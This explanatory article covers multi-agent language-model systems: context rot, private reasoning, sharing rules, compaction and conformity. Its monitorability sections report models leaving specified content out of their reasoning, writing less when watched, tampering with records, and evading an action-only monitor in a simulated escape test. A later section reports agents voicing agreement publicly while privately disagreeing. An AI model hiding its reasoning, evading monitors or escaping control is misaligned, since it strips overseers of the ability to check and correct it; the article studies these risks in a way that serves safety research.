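# Multi-agent language-model systems with private reasoning, sharing rules and context compaction

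## How a team of language-model agents is built

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of programs that exchange text while working on the same task. Each program, called an agent, repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and feeds the results back to the model. Developers build these teams for tasks too large for a single agent, such as researching a question with many sources. An agent typically reasons in text that the other agents never receive, shares only part of what it produces, and occasionally replaces its own history with a shorter version so that it can keep working. Many of the difficulties with these systems arise because these three practices discard or withhold text before anyone knows whether it will matter.

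### Tokens, contexts and the agent loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a conversion of about 1.33 tokens per English word. At that rate, *The Old Man and the Sea* is about 37,000 tokens long and *War and Peace* about 753,000. The text a model receives in one call is its context. The largest context it can accept is its context window, which must also have room for the model's reply. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol has one of a little over a million. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists a million for GPT-6 Astra.

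A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a program sustains a long working session by sending it a slightly longer text each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt, a list of items that each have a role determining how much weight they carry. In descending order of weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. "System prompt" is the usual name for the standing text at the top, before anything the user types. The prompt also describes the available tools, such as one that runs a command on the user's machine. The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and the values to run it with. The program executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the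 model produces an answer with no tool call.

The history grows with every tool result, and one request from a user can lead to hundreds of calls. The model receives nothing from the session except the text of the current call, so an instruction affects the next call only if that call's text includes it.

Long contexts are also expensive. Belcak and colleagues measured three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. When the conversation history in Codex passes a set length, the program replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction.

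### Context rot

Models don't use every part of a context equally well, so the size of the window isn't the only limit. Accuracy tends to fall as the context grows, which engineers call context rot.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is the report most often cited for the term. Chroma, a company that works on retrieval software, hid one sentence in a long text, asked 18 models a question that only this sentence answered, and varied only the length of the surrounding text. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. Chroma then added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't quite answer the question. For example, if the question was about a classmate's best writing tip, a distractor might give a college professor's. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further.

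The cause is less settled. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points to the transformer, the architecture behind these models, which relates every token to every other. For n tokens that makes n² pairs, which stretches the model's capacity to handle them. Models also get less training on long texts, because most training texts are short.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, has a sharper account, at least for looking things up. Inside the model each token gets a score for how well it matches what the model needs at that moment, and the model turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. Call the evidence's score $s$ and the scores of the $n$ other tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$. The evidence then keeps a share $A$ of the attention:

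$$A = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + e^{t_1} + \dots + e^{t_n}}$$

If the evidence has an attention score of 10 and a thousand filler tokens each score 0, the evidence gets 96% of the attention. If one rival also scores 10, the evidence's share drops to 49%. Liu's experiments produced similar results. A small model had to recall a four-digit code from a text of up to 32,000 tokens. With neutral filler, it was right at least 96% of the time. When statements of the same form as the evidence took the filler's place, it was right 11 to 21% of the time. Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different value for the same code. Across five models, the evidence's share of attention explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained at most 8%.

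Liu tested models of at most 3 billion parameters on one artificial task and measured attention without manipulating it, so the causal claim remains open. The result also doesn't fit neatly with Chroma's, in which unrelated text alone did harm. The filler may explain part of the difference, because Chroma used real essays and papers, often on the same subject as the hidden sentence, rather than random numbers. Liu's result is more worrying for agents because an agent's history is full of competing information, such as an old price and a new one, or a first plan and its replacement.

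The newest models have made large gains on retrieval. In one OpenAI test, a model must find the right one of eight lookalike items in a very long conversation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports 76% for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens and 18.5% for the older Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.3% for that model at between 512,000 and a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the standing problems with long contexts.

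Finding one item in a long context is easier than tracking many. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes one standard long-context test as largely saturated for frontier models, but GPT-5.4's performance began to decline beyond about 40,000 tokens on a test that requires tracking many items at once. Answering questions about documents also gets harder with length. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all but one of 26 models lost accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The most accurate of them at 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1, fell from 95.5% to 90.5%.

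Agents that search the web fail in a different way. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran four open-weight models on questions that need long chains of searches. As the history grew, the models more often stopped with no answer, or with a wrong answer that their own reasoning marked as unverified. This happened well before the context window was full. On one set of questions, Qwen3.5 was right 35.0% of the time and ended 53.4% of its runs in one of those two ways. Prompting it to keep searching reduced that share to 53.0%. For another of the models, runs with more failed searches in their history were generally more likely to end like this than other runs of similar length. That again suggests the content of the history matters as well as its size.

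Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, instead attributes failure to the number of steps. If each step succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the rest, a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $r^H$. At $r = 0.98$, fifty steps leave a 36% chance of success. Mittal gave nine models the same chains of operations, once with the full history and once with only a short window of it, and success fell faster with the shortened history. This suggests that a shorter context isn't always better. But the cut removed the agent's own earlier work along with the clutter, and the models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old. When Belcak and colleagues had two much stronger models summarise their histories instead, accuracy on long tasks never fell more than 3.7 percentage points and sometimes rose. A shorter context seems to help or do no harm as long as it keeps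 the right information, though that is hard to ensure.

### Three ways to lay out a team

Splitting the work among several agents is one way to keep each agent's context short. In the most common layout, an orchestrator divides the task among subagents, which each work on one part and report back. The orchestrator can use a subagent just as it would a tool, by sending a request and getting text back. Anthropic describes subagents that use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If a subagent goes through 40,000 tokens and returns 2,000, the orchestrator has to work from a twentieth of the text.

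Group discussion has no such hierarchy. Every agent answers the same question alone, then receives the others' answers and reasoning and revises its own answer. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced this method, called multi-agent debate, for language models in 2023, usually with three agents and two rounds, according to *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (2026). The amount of text grows quickly with the number of agents, because each round delivers $N(N-1)$ answers among $N$ agents, or 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. In a variant from the same year, debaters were told to disagree and a judge decided between them. Adding debaters made the results worse because the arguments filled the context.

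The other option is a shared board, a common document that all agents read and write. The idea goes back to the blackboard systems of the 1970s, especially Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program at Carnegie Mellon University whose separate modules posted guesses in a common data structure and built on each other's guesses. In a recent version for language models, agents planning travel share a notebook to which they can only add entries. Because no agent changes or deletes anything, they can write without waiting for each other. If they could edit each other's entries, they would need locks or some other way to settle conflicts.

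Real systems mix these layouts. An orchestrator may keep a board for its subagents, or call a discussion when two reports disagree.

### What every design has to settle

In any layout, someone has to decide what stays private. Private deliberation is text an agent produces while reasoning and does not share with the other agents. Withholding it saves a lot of space in their contexts, but also hides the agent's doubts and the options it discarded.

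The team also needs a sharing rule, which determines which outputs reach which agents. Anything an agent sends to one or more others is a public message. Developers can fix the rule in code, for example by forwarding only the final answer, or leave the choice to the model.

The remaining decision is what an agent keeps when it shortens its history and what it writes to lasting memory outside the context. The usual historical reference is MemGPT, a 2023 system that let the model move text in and out of its own context, an idea borrowed from how operating systems move data between fast memory and disk. In most agent programs today, according to Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, the program triggers compaction at a fixed threshold and the model only writes the summary. When they let four models choose when to compact, three compacted in 42 to 53%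 of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4%.

A message, memory entry or summary has to be written before anyone knows what questions it will need to answer, so it may leave out a detail that later turns out to be critical. Anthropic makes this point about compaction, but it also applies to reports from one agent to another.

### An invented example: the purchasing team

An invented example team has an orchestrator, an order agent with access to the purchase records, a delivery agent with access to photographs from the loading bay, and a reviewer that checks plans before the team carries them out. The user tells the orchestrator that the new connectors do not fit, asks it to fix the problem, and adds, "buy nothing above $100 without asking me". This last request is a standing instruction, a rule about how to work that still applies after the turn in which the user gave it.

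The orchestrator sends out two short questions: which connector did we order, and which one arrived?

The order agent opens the purchase order, which lists 20 eight-pin connectors. According to the same page, the supplier replaces wrong deliveries for free within 14 days. Nobody asked about replacements, so the order agent replies only "Ordered: 20 eight-pin connectors."

The delivery agent looks at a photograph of the bag, but the label is smudged. It concludes in its private reasoning that the digit is probably a 6 but might be an 8, and it replies, "Delivered: 20 six-pin connectors."

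The orchestrator, unlike either subagent, now has both facts and concludes that the supplier sent the wrong part. It drafts a plan to buy twenty eight-pin connectors for $140 and sends the plan to the reviewer with the two reports attached. The reviewer finds that the plan follows from the reports and approves it.

| Text | Orchestrator | Order agent | Delivery agent | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
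| User's request with the $100 rule | yes | no | no | no |
| Purchase order with the free-replacement term | no | yes | no | no |
| Photograph of the smudged label | no | no | yes | no |
| Delivery agent's doubt about the digit | no | no | yes | no |
| "Ordered: 20 eight-pin connectors" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Delivered: 20 six-pin connectors" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Plan to spend $140 | yes | no | no | yes |
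| Reviewer's approval | yes | no | no | yes |

The plan is poor even though every agent did what the text in its context called for. The replacement could have been free, and the finding about the delivery is less certain than it looks. The reviewer could not have caught either problem. Its approval also has no bearing on the $100 rule, because that rule was never in its context. Only the orchestrator has the rule, and as long as the rule stays in its context, its next step is to ask the user. If the orchestrator compacts its history first and the summary omits the rule, no agent on the team will have it.

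## Private deliberation: what it is and from whom it is private

In the purchasing team, the delivery agent's doubt about the smudged digit was private deliberation, because no other agent received it. Text is private in this sense whether or not the agent receives it again in a later call, and whether or not a user or a monitoring program can read it. Researchers write about the "private thoughts" of agents in several arrangements that differ on these points.

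### Four kinds of private text

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its answer in the same call. The delivery agent's "Probably a 6 but might be an 8" is part of its trace. The trace can affect the answer because it is in the model's context when the model generates the answer. The trace is lost when the call ends unless the program copies it into the next call.

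A scratchpad lasts longer than a single call. The agent writes a note, and the program includes it in later calls, where the agent can revise it. If the delivery agent writes "label smudged, look again before anyone orders", it will still have that warning twenty calls later.

A model writes traces and scratchpads only when something, such as a message or a tool result, starts a call. Some systems also run a background process that writes text between turns, while other participants are talking. Liu, Xia and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with Thoughtful AI*, define a "thoughtful" system as one that keeps generating and developing intermediate text throughout an interaction and communicates only some of it. This text need not be secret. In ThinkaloudLM, one of their example designs, users watch half-finished ideas appear and can refine or discard them before the system replies.

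A private answer is an agent's reply to a question that a researcher asks in a separate call no other agent sees, such as "How likely is it that the digit is an 8?" The reply measures how the model responds to that question at that moment. It isn't a record of the agent's earlier reasoning, and different wording might have produced a different answer. Researchers mostly compare private answers with the agent's public messages to see whether they match.

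### Peers, users and overseers

The sharing rule keeps text private from peers, but whether users can read it depends on the company that sells the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what the main vendors offered in May 2026. Anthropic's interface could return the full trace, a summary or nothing, and the default for the Fable and Mythos models was nothing. OpenAI's returned a summary and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the trace. Developers face the same limits, so a developer using one of these OpenAI models couldn't let the orchestrator read the delivery agent's full reasoning. A summary might well leave out the doubt about the digit.

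Overseers are the people and programs that check what agents do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well overseers can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers typically have one model review another agent's actions and the reasoning text where it planned them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Such a monitor could read the delivery agent's doubt even though the orchestrator could not. That might not help the purchase, though, because a monitor that looks for misconduct wouldn't necessarily pass on a doubt about a digit.

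### How Inner Thoughts decides when to speak

An agent with private text needs some way to decide what to say aloud. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a framework that makes this decision explicit for chatbots in group conversations.

Liu and colleagues started from a weakness in the usual method, next-speaker prediction, in which a model predicts who will speak next from the last few messages and the chatbot speaks if it is the one predicted. On a collection of real group chats, GPT-4o predicted the next speaker correctly 69.7% of the time when a message addressed one person. When a message was open to everyone, as about 95% were, its accuracy was 12.1%, slightly below the 12.7% expected from random guessing. Prompting it to reason first raised that only to 18.7%. Liu and colleagues concluded that who speaks up depends largely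 on things that aren't in the transcript, such as whether someone has anything to add.

To find out what those things are, they recruited 24 people in groups of three. Each group held four ten-minute text chats: planning a trip, chatting casually, debating and brainstorming. Afterwards the participants went through each chat message by message and explained what they had been thinking, whether they had wanted to say it, and why they did or didn't. Two researchers sorted 394 quotes from these sessions into themes and drew eight rules from them:

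| Rule | Mentions | People tended to speak when |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 77 | the topic touched their knowledge, interests or experience |
| Information gap | 33 | something was missing or unclear |
| Balance | 33 | they had not been taking up too much of the conversation |
| Coherence | 30 | the thought followed from the previous message |
| Dynamics | 30 | the chat had paused and nobody else seemed about to speak |
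| Expected impact | 23 | the thought would add to or redirect the discussion |
| Originality | 16 | nobody had made the point yet |
| Urgency | 14 | an error or misunderstanding needed correcting soon |

The framework applies these rules in a cycle of five stages: trigger, retrieval, thought formation, evaluation and participation. A new message, or ten seconds of silence, triggers the cycle. The program then retrieves entries from the chatbot's memory that relate to the latest message. Each entry $x$ gets a score against the message $u$:

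$$\text{saliency}(x,u) = \max\big(\text{sim}(x,u'),\ \text{sim}(x,u)\big)\cdot w_x\cdot 0.95^{\,t-\tau_x}$$

Here "sim" measures how close two texts are in meaning, $u'$ is a language model's one-sentence interpretation of the message, $w_x$ is a weight that the user can set, and $t-\tau_x$ is the number of steps since the program last used the entry. Entries that score above 0.3 go on to the next stage. The last factor lowers an entry's score by 40% after ten steps without use.

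A language model then writes a few thoughts, each under 15 words long. Some are quick reactions to the last messages, and others, like "I should mention the picnic we had last weekend", draw on the retrieved memories. The new thoughts join earlier ones in a reservoir that the other participants never see.

In the evaluation stage, a model rates each new thought from 1 to 5 for how strongly the chatbot would want to express it now. Before it gives a rating, the prompt makes it pick the two strongest reasons for speaking and the two strongest against, which the researchers found made the ratings less inflated. The program then averages the possible ratings $s$, weighted by the probability $p(s)$ that the model assigns to each, and adds 2% for every step since the chatbot last spoke, at time $\tau_p$:

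$$\text{score} = 1.02^{\,t-\tau_p}\sum_{s=1}^{5} p(s)\,s$$

Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.6 on a rating of 3 and 0.4 on a rating of 4, which gives an average score of 3.4. One chatbot in the study had a threshold of 3.59, so it would hold this thought back for three steps, until the score reached 3.61. A more reserved chatbot with a threshold of 4.09 would hold the same thought back for ten steps.

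When anyone may speak next, the chatbot expresses its highest-scoring thought if it passes the threshold. Otherwise it stays silent or, with a probability the user sets, makes one of its quick reactions. If someone has asked another participant a question, the chatbot interrupts only when a thought passes a separate interruption threshold. Thoughts it doesn't express remain in the reservoir. In one simulated chat, a thought about a morning run stayed there until the conversation turned to the weather.

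The reservoir would also be useful in a working team. An agent could leave a detail out of its report and bring it up when a later question makes it relevant, instead of having to guess in advance what others will ask. This works only while the reservoir lasts and only if the agent receives the later conversation.

Liu and colleagues tested the framework on 100 simulated conversations among four chatbots, 50 run by Inner Thoughts and 50 by next-speaker prediction. Ten people each watched five pairs of conversations. They preferred the Inner Thoughts version 82% of the time and rated it higher on all seven scales, including coherence and the appropriateness of turns. The Inner Thoughts chatbots used their thoughts to decide both when to speak and what to say, while the others wrote from a fixed persona, so the test can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of content.

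All of these simulated conversations were small talk, and some of the rules suit small talk better than work. Participants held back when they expected someone else to cover the point later, or when they wanted to give others room. But in the purchasing team, only the delivery agent has the photograph, so if it leaves the point to others, nobody will make it.

### What a scratchpad adds to teamwork

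*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested private text in teams that had tasks to complete. Its benchmark, ALEM, is a survival game in which three agents gather materials, craft tools and fight monsters. Some tasks require several agents to act in the same step, and others require one agent to start the task and another to finish it within a short time.

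At every step, each agent gets a fresh prompt with the rules, its last eight observations and actions, its teammates' messages and its own scratchpad. The agent returns one action and can also return reasoning, a message and new scratchpad text. The prompt doesn't include its earlier reasoning, so a plan lasts beyond the current step only if the agent writes it in the scratchpad or a message.

On the hardest setting, the researchers removed one component at a time from two teams of agents, one using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other using Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open-weight model. The scores are percentages of the maximum reward, with separate figures for coordination tasks and the game's basic tasks.

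| Component removed | Gemini, coordination | Gemini, basic | Gemma, coordination | Gemma, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Scratchpad | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Reasoning (for Gemini, cut to the minimum) | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Coordination suffered most when the agents couldn't send messages. Removing the scratchpad did less harm, and apparently only to Gemini. The estimate of Gemini's loss is rough, because it comes from ten runs and the 95% interval for the full team's score is 13.5 to 21.5.

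What the agents wrote probably explains this. An ordered plan appeared in 68.7% of Gemini's entries and 32.5% of Gemma's. Some of Gemini's plans assigned an action to each coming turn, such as moving west on turn 10 and handing over wood on turn 11. Gemma mostly wrote a single line with its position and status, which the next observation often repeated. A scratchpad seems to help when it holds information the agent couldn't otherwise recover.

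Reasoning was the only component whose removal lowered all four scores. It also affected what the agents wrote in their scratchpads and messages. When the researchers cut Gemini's reasoning to the minimum, its average scratchpad entry shrank from 207 characters to 69 and its average message from 132 to 53. With full reasoning, when Gemini's trace contained a plan, the agent also recorded a plan in its scratchpad or a message 88.8% of the time. For Gemma the figure was 60.3%, so about two times in five it wrote down no plan that it or its teammates could use later.

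### When messages understate what an agent does

Agents' actions may reveal more than their messages. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, compared the two in a simulated trading firm with a founder, a manager and two traders, all run by Llama 3.3 70B. In each review, the manager used a single model call to write to both traders and split a fixed 2 units of capital between them. The founder put the manager under one of five levels of pressure. The traders' ranking had no consequences at the two mildest levels but affected their capital at the other three.

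The manager's wording gave little sign of that pressure. Explicit threats to take capital away appeared in 0.3% of its 1,140 messages, and in fewer than 1% at every level. The split of capital between the two traders changed more. The average gap between their shares was 0.55 under the mild directives and 0.85 under the stricter ones, equivalent to splits of about 1.28 and 0.72 versus 1.43 and 0.57.

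The manager's tone didn't usually contradict its allocations. In the 21% of reviews where both moved in a clear direction, they conflicted 31.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% expected by chance. Most reviews contained no clear praise or criticism. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the risk as understatement rather than deception, and recommend that monitors track allocations as well as messages.

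That advice is sensible, but the evidence for a large effect of pressure is weak. The gap peaked at the second-strictest level, and without that level the difference drops from 0.30 to 0.18, with an interval that barely excludes zero. The researchers searched for threats using a fixed list of phrases, which missed at least three threats of dismissal. They also didn't test whether someone reading the full messages could have guessed the allocations.

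The traders' private scratchpads helped predict their decisions in the same round but not in the next. Each trader received a signal about the market and could share it or keep it. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict when a trader would withhold a signal at a cost to the firm. Adding the scratchpad to the other information raised the predictor's score for same-round decisions from 0.164 to 0.256, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The useful notes contained wording such as "will not" and "not share", so they probably revealed a choice the trader was already making rather than a tendency to withhold signals.

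### Does private text show why an agent acted?

Overseers read private text partly because they hope to learn an agent's reasons. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that when models reason in human language, overseers have an imperfect and possibly fragile chance to spot an intent to misbehave. At the end of that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) described reading this reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

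A trace can be useful without being a full explanation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes three things a reader may want to learn from a trace. Two of them are process, meaning the steps the model took or the topics it considered, and influence, meaning what caused the model to give its answer. A trace may list every step of a calculation and still omit what determined the final choice. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models relied on a cue in the prompt and never mentioned it in their reasoning.

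The more a model can do without writing anything down, the less its trace has to contain. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests. The models AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such students at most about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The group that produced this estimate had earlier used data up to April 2026 to make a median forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

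AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and it is unknown how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. If agents change their reasoning depending on who they expect to read it, that reasoning is weak evidence of what they do at other times.

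OpenAI's own evaluations of GPT-6 Astra also found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, according to the model card as quoted by The Stack. If models keep getting better at reasoning without writing, their traces may become less complete even if no one intends it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties overseers depend on are weakening faster than the team had anticipated.

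Reasoning traces are still useful to overseers. Ifeng also describes cases in which OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records while their reasoning stayed transparent. AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile, especially where misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide. Monitoring actions alone can miss misbehaviour. In one AISI test, a monitor read only the actions of models told to escape a weakly protected simulated environment. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. Of the attempts it did make, 45% succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

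*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for reading traces to work, and attributes every failure it found in the literature to at least one unmet condition. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm, because even a complete and honest trace is no use if the monitor overlooks the important line.

These tests concern single agents and their overseers, but they suggest a rule of thumb for teams too. A doubt in an agent's private text is worth following up, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the agent had no doubts, because the model may not have written them down. In the purchasing team, an orchestrator that received the delivery agent's trace would learn about the smudged digit. With a different model, the trace might contain only "six-pin connectors", and the orchestrator couldn't tell whether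 the label was clear or the agent had guessed without recording it.

### Exchanging internal states instead of text

Some researchers let agents pass on the numbers that a model computes while it processes text, so that less depends on what an agent writes. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, developed a method for this called ThoughtComm. It starts from each agent's model state, a long list of numbers that the model has computed at the last token of its response. Zheng and colleagues assume that the states of all the agents together, $H$, come from a set of hidden variables $Z$ through an unknown function:

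$$H = f(Z)$$

The paper calls these variables thoughts. A variable belongs to an agent if changing it would change some part of that agent's state. $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the sets of variables that belong to agents A and B. The thoughts they share are $Z_A \cap Z_B$, and A's private thoughts relative to B are $Z_A \setminus Z_B$. Suppose A recommends taking a car to the airport because it is fast and holds luggage, and B recommends a train because it is fast and punctual. Speed is a shared thought, luggage space is private to A, and punctuality is private to B.

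In practice, an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode data and then rebuild it, estimates the variables from the combined states. A penalty during training favours solutions in which each variable affects few parts of the states. For each agent, the program selects the variables that belong to it and weights them by how many agents share them. A second small network turns the weighted variables into a few vectors that go in front of the agent's next prompt. The agents still exchange ordinary text.

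Teams of three Qwen3-1.7B agents using ThoughtComm solved 93.0% of a set of maths problems after two rounds of debate. A method that fine-tunes the whole models reached 75.8%, and a single model answering alone reached 43.6%. Across five models and two test sets, ThoughtComm beat the fine-tuning method in nine of ten comparisons and lost the tenth by less than a point. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the far larger models that run most serious agents.

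ThoughtComm is also more limited than the paper's comparison with telepathy suggests, because an agent receives only variables that already belong to it. A's private thought about luggage wouldn't reach B, and a doubt that only the delivery agent's state contained would never reach the orchestrator. The exchange strengthens what agents have in common, which may be why it helps them agree on an answer to a problem they can all see in full, but a team whose members hold different facts needs another way to share them.

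Ramp Labs' *Latent Briefing* has the more practical aim of giving a subagent the benefit of the orchestrator's history without making the subagent read it all. As a model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers for every token at each layer: a key, which is used to determine how much the model draws on that token, and a value, which is the content it draws. These keys and values make up the KV cache. Ramp Labs used Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and Qwen3-14B as the subagent.

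For each new request, the subagent's model processes the orchestrator's history and the request. The program scores every position in the history by how much attention it gets from the request, keeps the positions that score above a threshold, and recalculates their values to make up for what it removed. The subagent then answers from this smaller cache. Reducing the cache takes about 1.7 seconds, while Ramp Labs says a written summary takes 20 to 60 seconds.

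This order of steps avoids a problem with reports and summaries, which can leave out details that a later request needs. For each new request, the program goes back to the full history and decides what to keep, so a detail that one request didn't need is still available for the next.

The measured benefits are less certain. Ramp Labs reports a median reduction in total tokens of 21 to 31% in one place and 42 to 49% in another, both for the best settings. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points in each of three conditions, but each condition had only 42 questions, so the gain is one more correct answer in each. Ramp Labs also chose the best threshold for each condition after seeing the results. On the longer documents, stronger compression lowered accuracy from 45% to 33%, a loss of about five answers.

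ThoughtComm needs access to every agent's internal numbers, so it can't use closed models, which companies offer only through an interface. Latent Briefing needs this access only for the subagent, so the orchestrator can be a closed model.

People lose the ability to check what passed between the agents. A developer using Latent Briefing can still read the orchestrator's history and could list the positions that the program kept, but the recalculated values don't correspond to any sentence the subagent received. ThoughtComm's variables come without names because its mathematical guarantee holds only up to relabelling. Zheng and colleagues supplied the names "speed" and "luggage" for their example. If the purchasing team worked this way, the reviewer could no longer find the words "Delivered: 20 six-pin connectors" in the log and ask the delivery agent what that report was based on.

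## When agents say something other than their private answer

Suppose four agents each receive the photograph of the smudged label. Three report a 6. The fourth reads an 8 in its private reasoning but also reports a 6. The orchestrator has four matching reports and no sign that any agent disagreed. This can happen because nothing forces an agent's message to match its private reasoning.

This does no harm if the label does show a 6. But if it shows an 8, the group has lost its only correct answer, and any other agent with doubts now faces a larger majority. The risk is greatest in hidden-profile tasks, which are group decisions where members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that different members hold. An agent in such a task may disagree because it has a fact the others lack.

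### Conformity in groups of agents

In psychology, conformity means shifting towards a group's answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, actors all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question before the real participant replied, and many participants then gave that answer too. Conformity can be informational, when a person takes the others' answers as evidence, or normative, when a person wants to be accepted or avoid conflict. Someone with a normative motive has a reason to agree aloud while privately keeping a different answer.

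Language models seem to show both kinds of conformity. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, designed tasks to separate the two and found signs of normative conformity in up to five of six models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that models also conform more when they vote by name rather than by secret ballot, or when their peers are colleagues they will keep working with.

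The size of the majority has a less consistent effect. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that conformity grew with the number of unanimous peers, but in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ten peers often had no more effect than five. All the models in the 2026 study conformed, but mainly when the group's answer was close to their own.

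In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two agents debate decisions such as whether to promote an employee. On every turn, the agent gave both a public reply and a confidential one, based on the same history. The two replies took different sides in 2.8% of turns in the basic scenario. When the prompt gave one agent a social reason to agree, such as a debt to a sponsor, that agent's replies took different sides in 39.9% of turns, although no prompt told it to agree. In one confidential reply, an agent wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence". The rate ranged from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

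Agents can fail to oppose a policy in public even when most of the group privately opposes it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss a policy and assigned 16 of them a private view against it. Depending on the model, 64 to 94% of those 16 didn't oppose it in public. YS then inserted a message from an open objector. For seven of the eight models, this substantially increased opposition in at most 26% of scenarios. The prompts had told the dissenters that they wanted to fit in and had suggested they were alone. When YS removed both elements, 52 to 92% still conformed. But the private views also came from the prompt, so the experiment measures whether agents voice an opinion they were given. They may behave differently with a conclusion they reached by working on a problem.

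It is also easy to overcount conformity. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o agents to reconsider their answers to multiple-choice questions on which a group of five had disagreed. Agents given no information about the others changed 37% of their answers. Where agents had kept their answer, they switched to a peer's answer 29.3% of the time once they received their peers' answers. Those 960 switches included 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. So an agent that changes its answer after a discussion may not have been influenced by its peers, and the change may have corrected an error.

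### A model of withheld dissent

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, developed a mathematical model of when discussion can rescue a group whose majority starts out wrong. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and each answer is simply right or wrong. In every round, an agent sees the latest public answers of $q$ peers. If their majority agrees with its private answer, it states that answer. If not, it may withhold its dissent and state the majority's answer. Four numbers describe what happens:

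| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $c$ | withholding rate: the probability that an agent states the majority's answer when its private answer differs |
| $a$ | internalisation rate: the probability that an agent that withheld its answer then adopts the majority's answer privately |
| $\rho$ | reconsideration rate: an agent that states its own answer reconsiders it with probability $\rho$ times the share of visible answers that disagree |
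| $r$ | the probability that an agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer |

Consider a group in which nearly every agent is wrong. Let $Z_t$ be the small share of agents that are privately right in round $t$, and $Y_t$ the share that are publicly right. An agent that is privately right almost always faces peers who all disagree with it. With probability $c$ it withholds, and then it remains right with probability $1-a$. With probability $1-c$ it speaks up. Because every visible answer disagrees, it reconsiders with probability $\rho$ and ends up wrong with probability $\rho(1-r)$. Its overall chance of still being right after the round is

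$$T = c(1-a) + (1-c)\big(1-\rho(1-r)\big)$$

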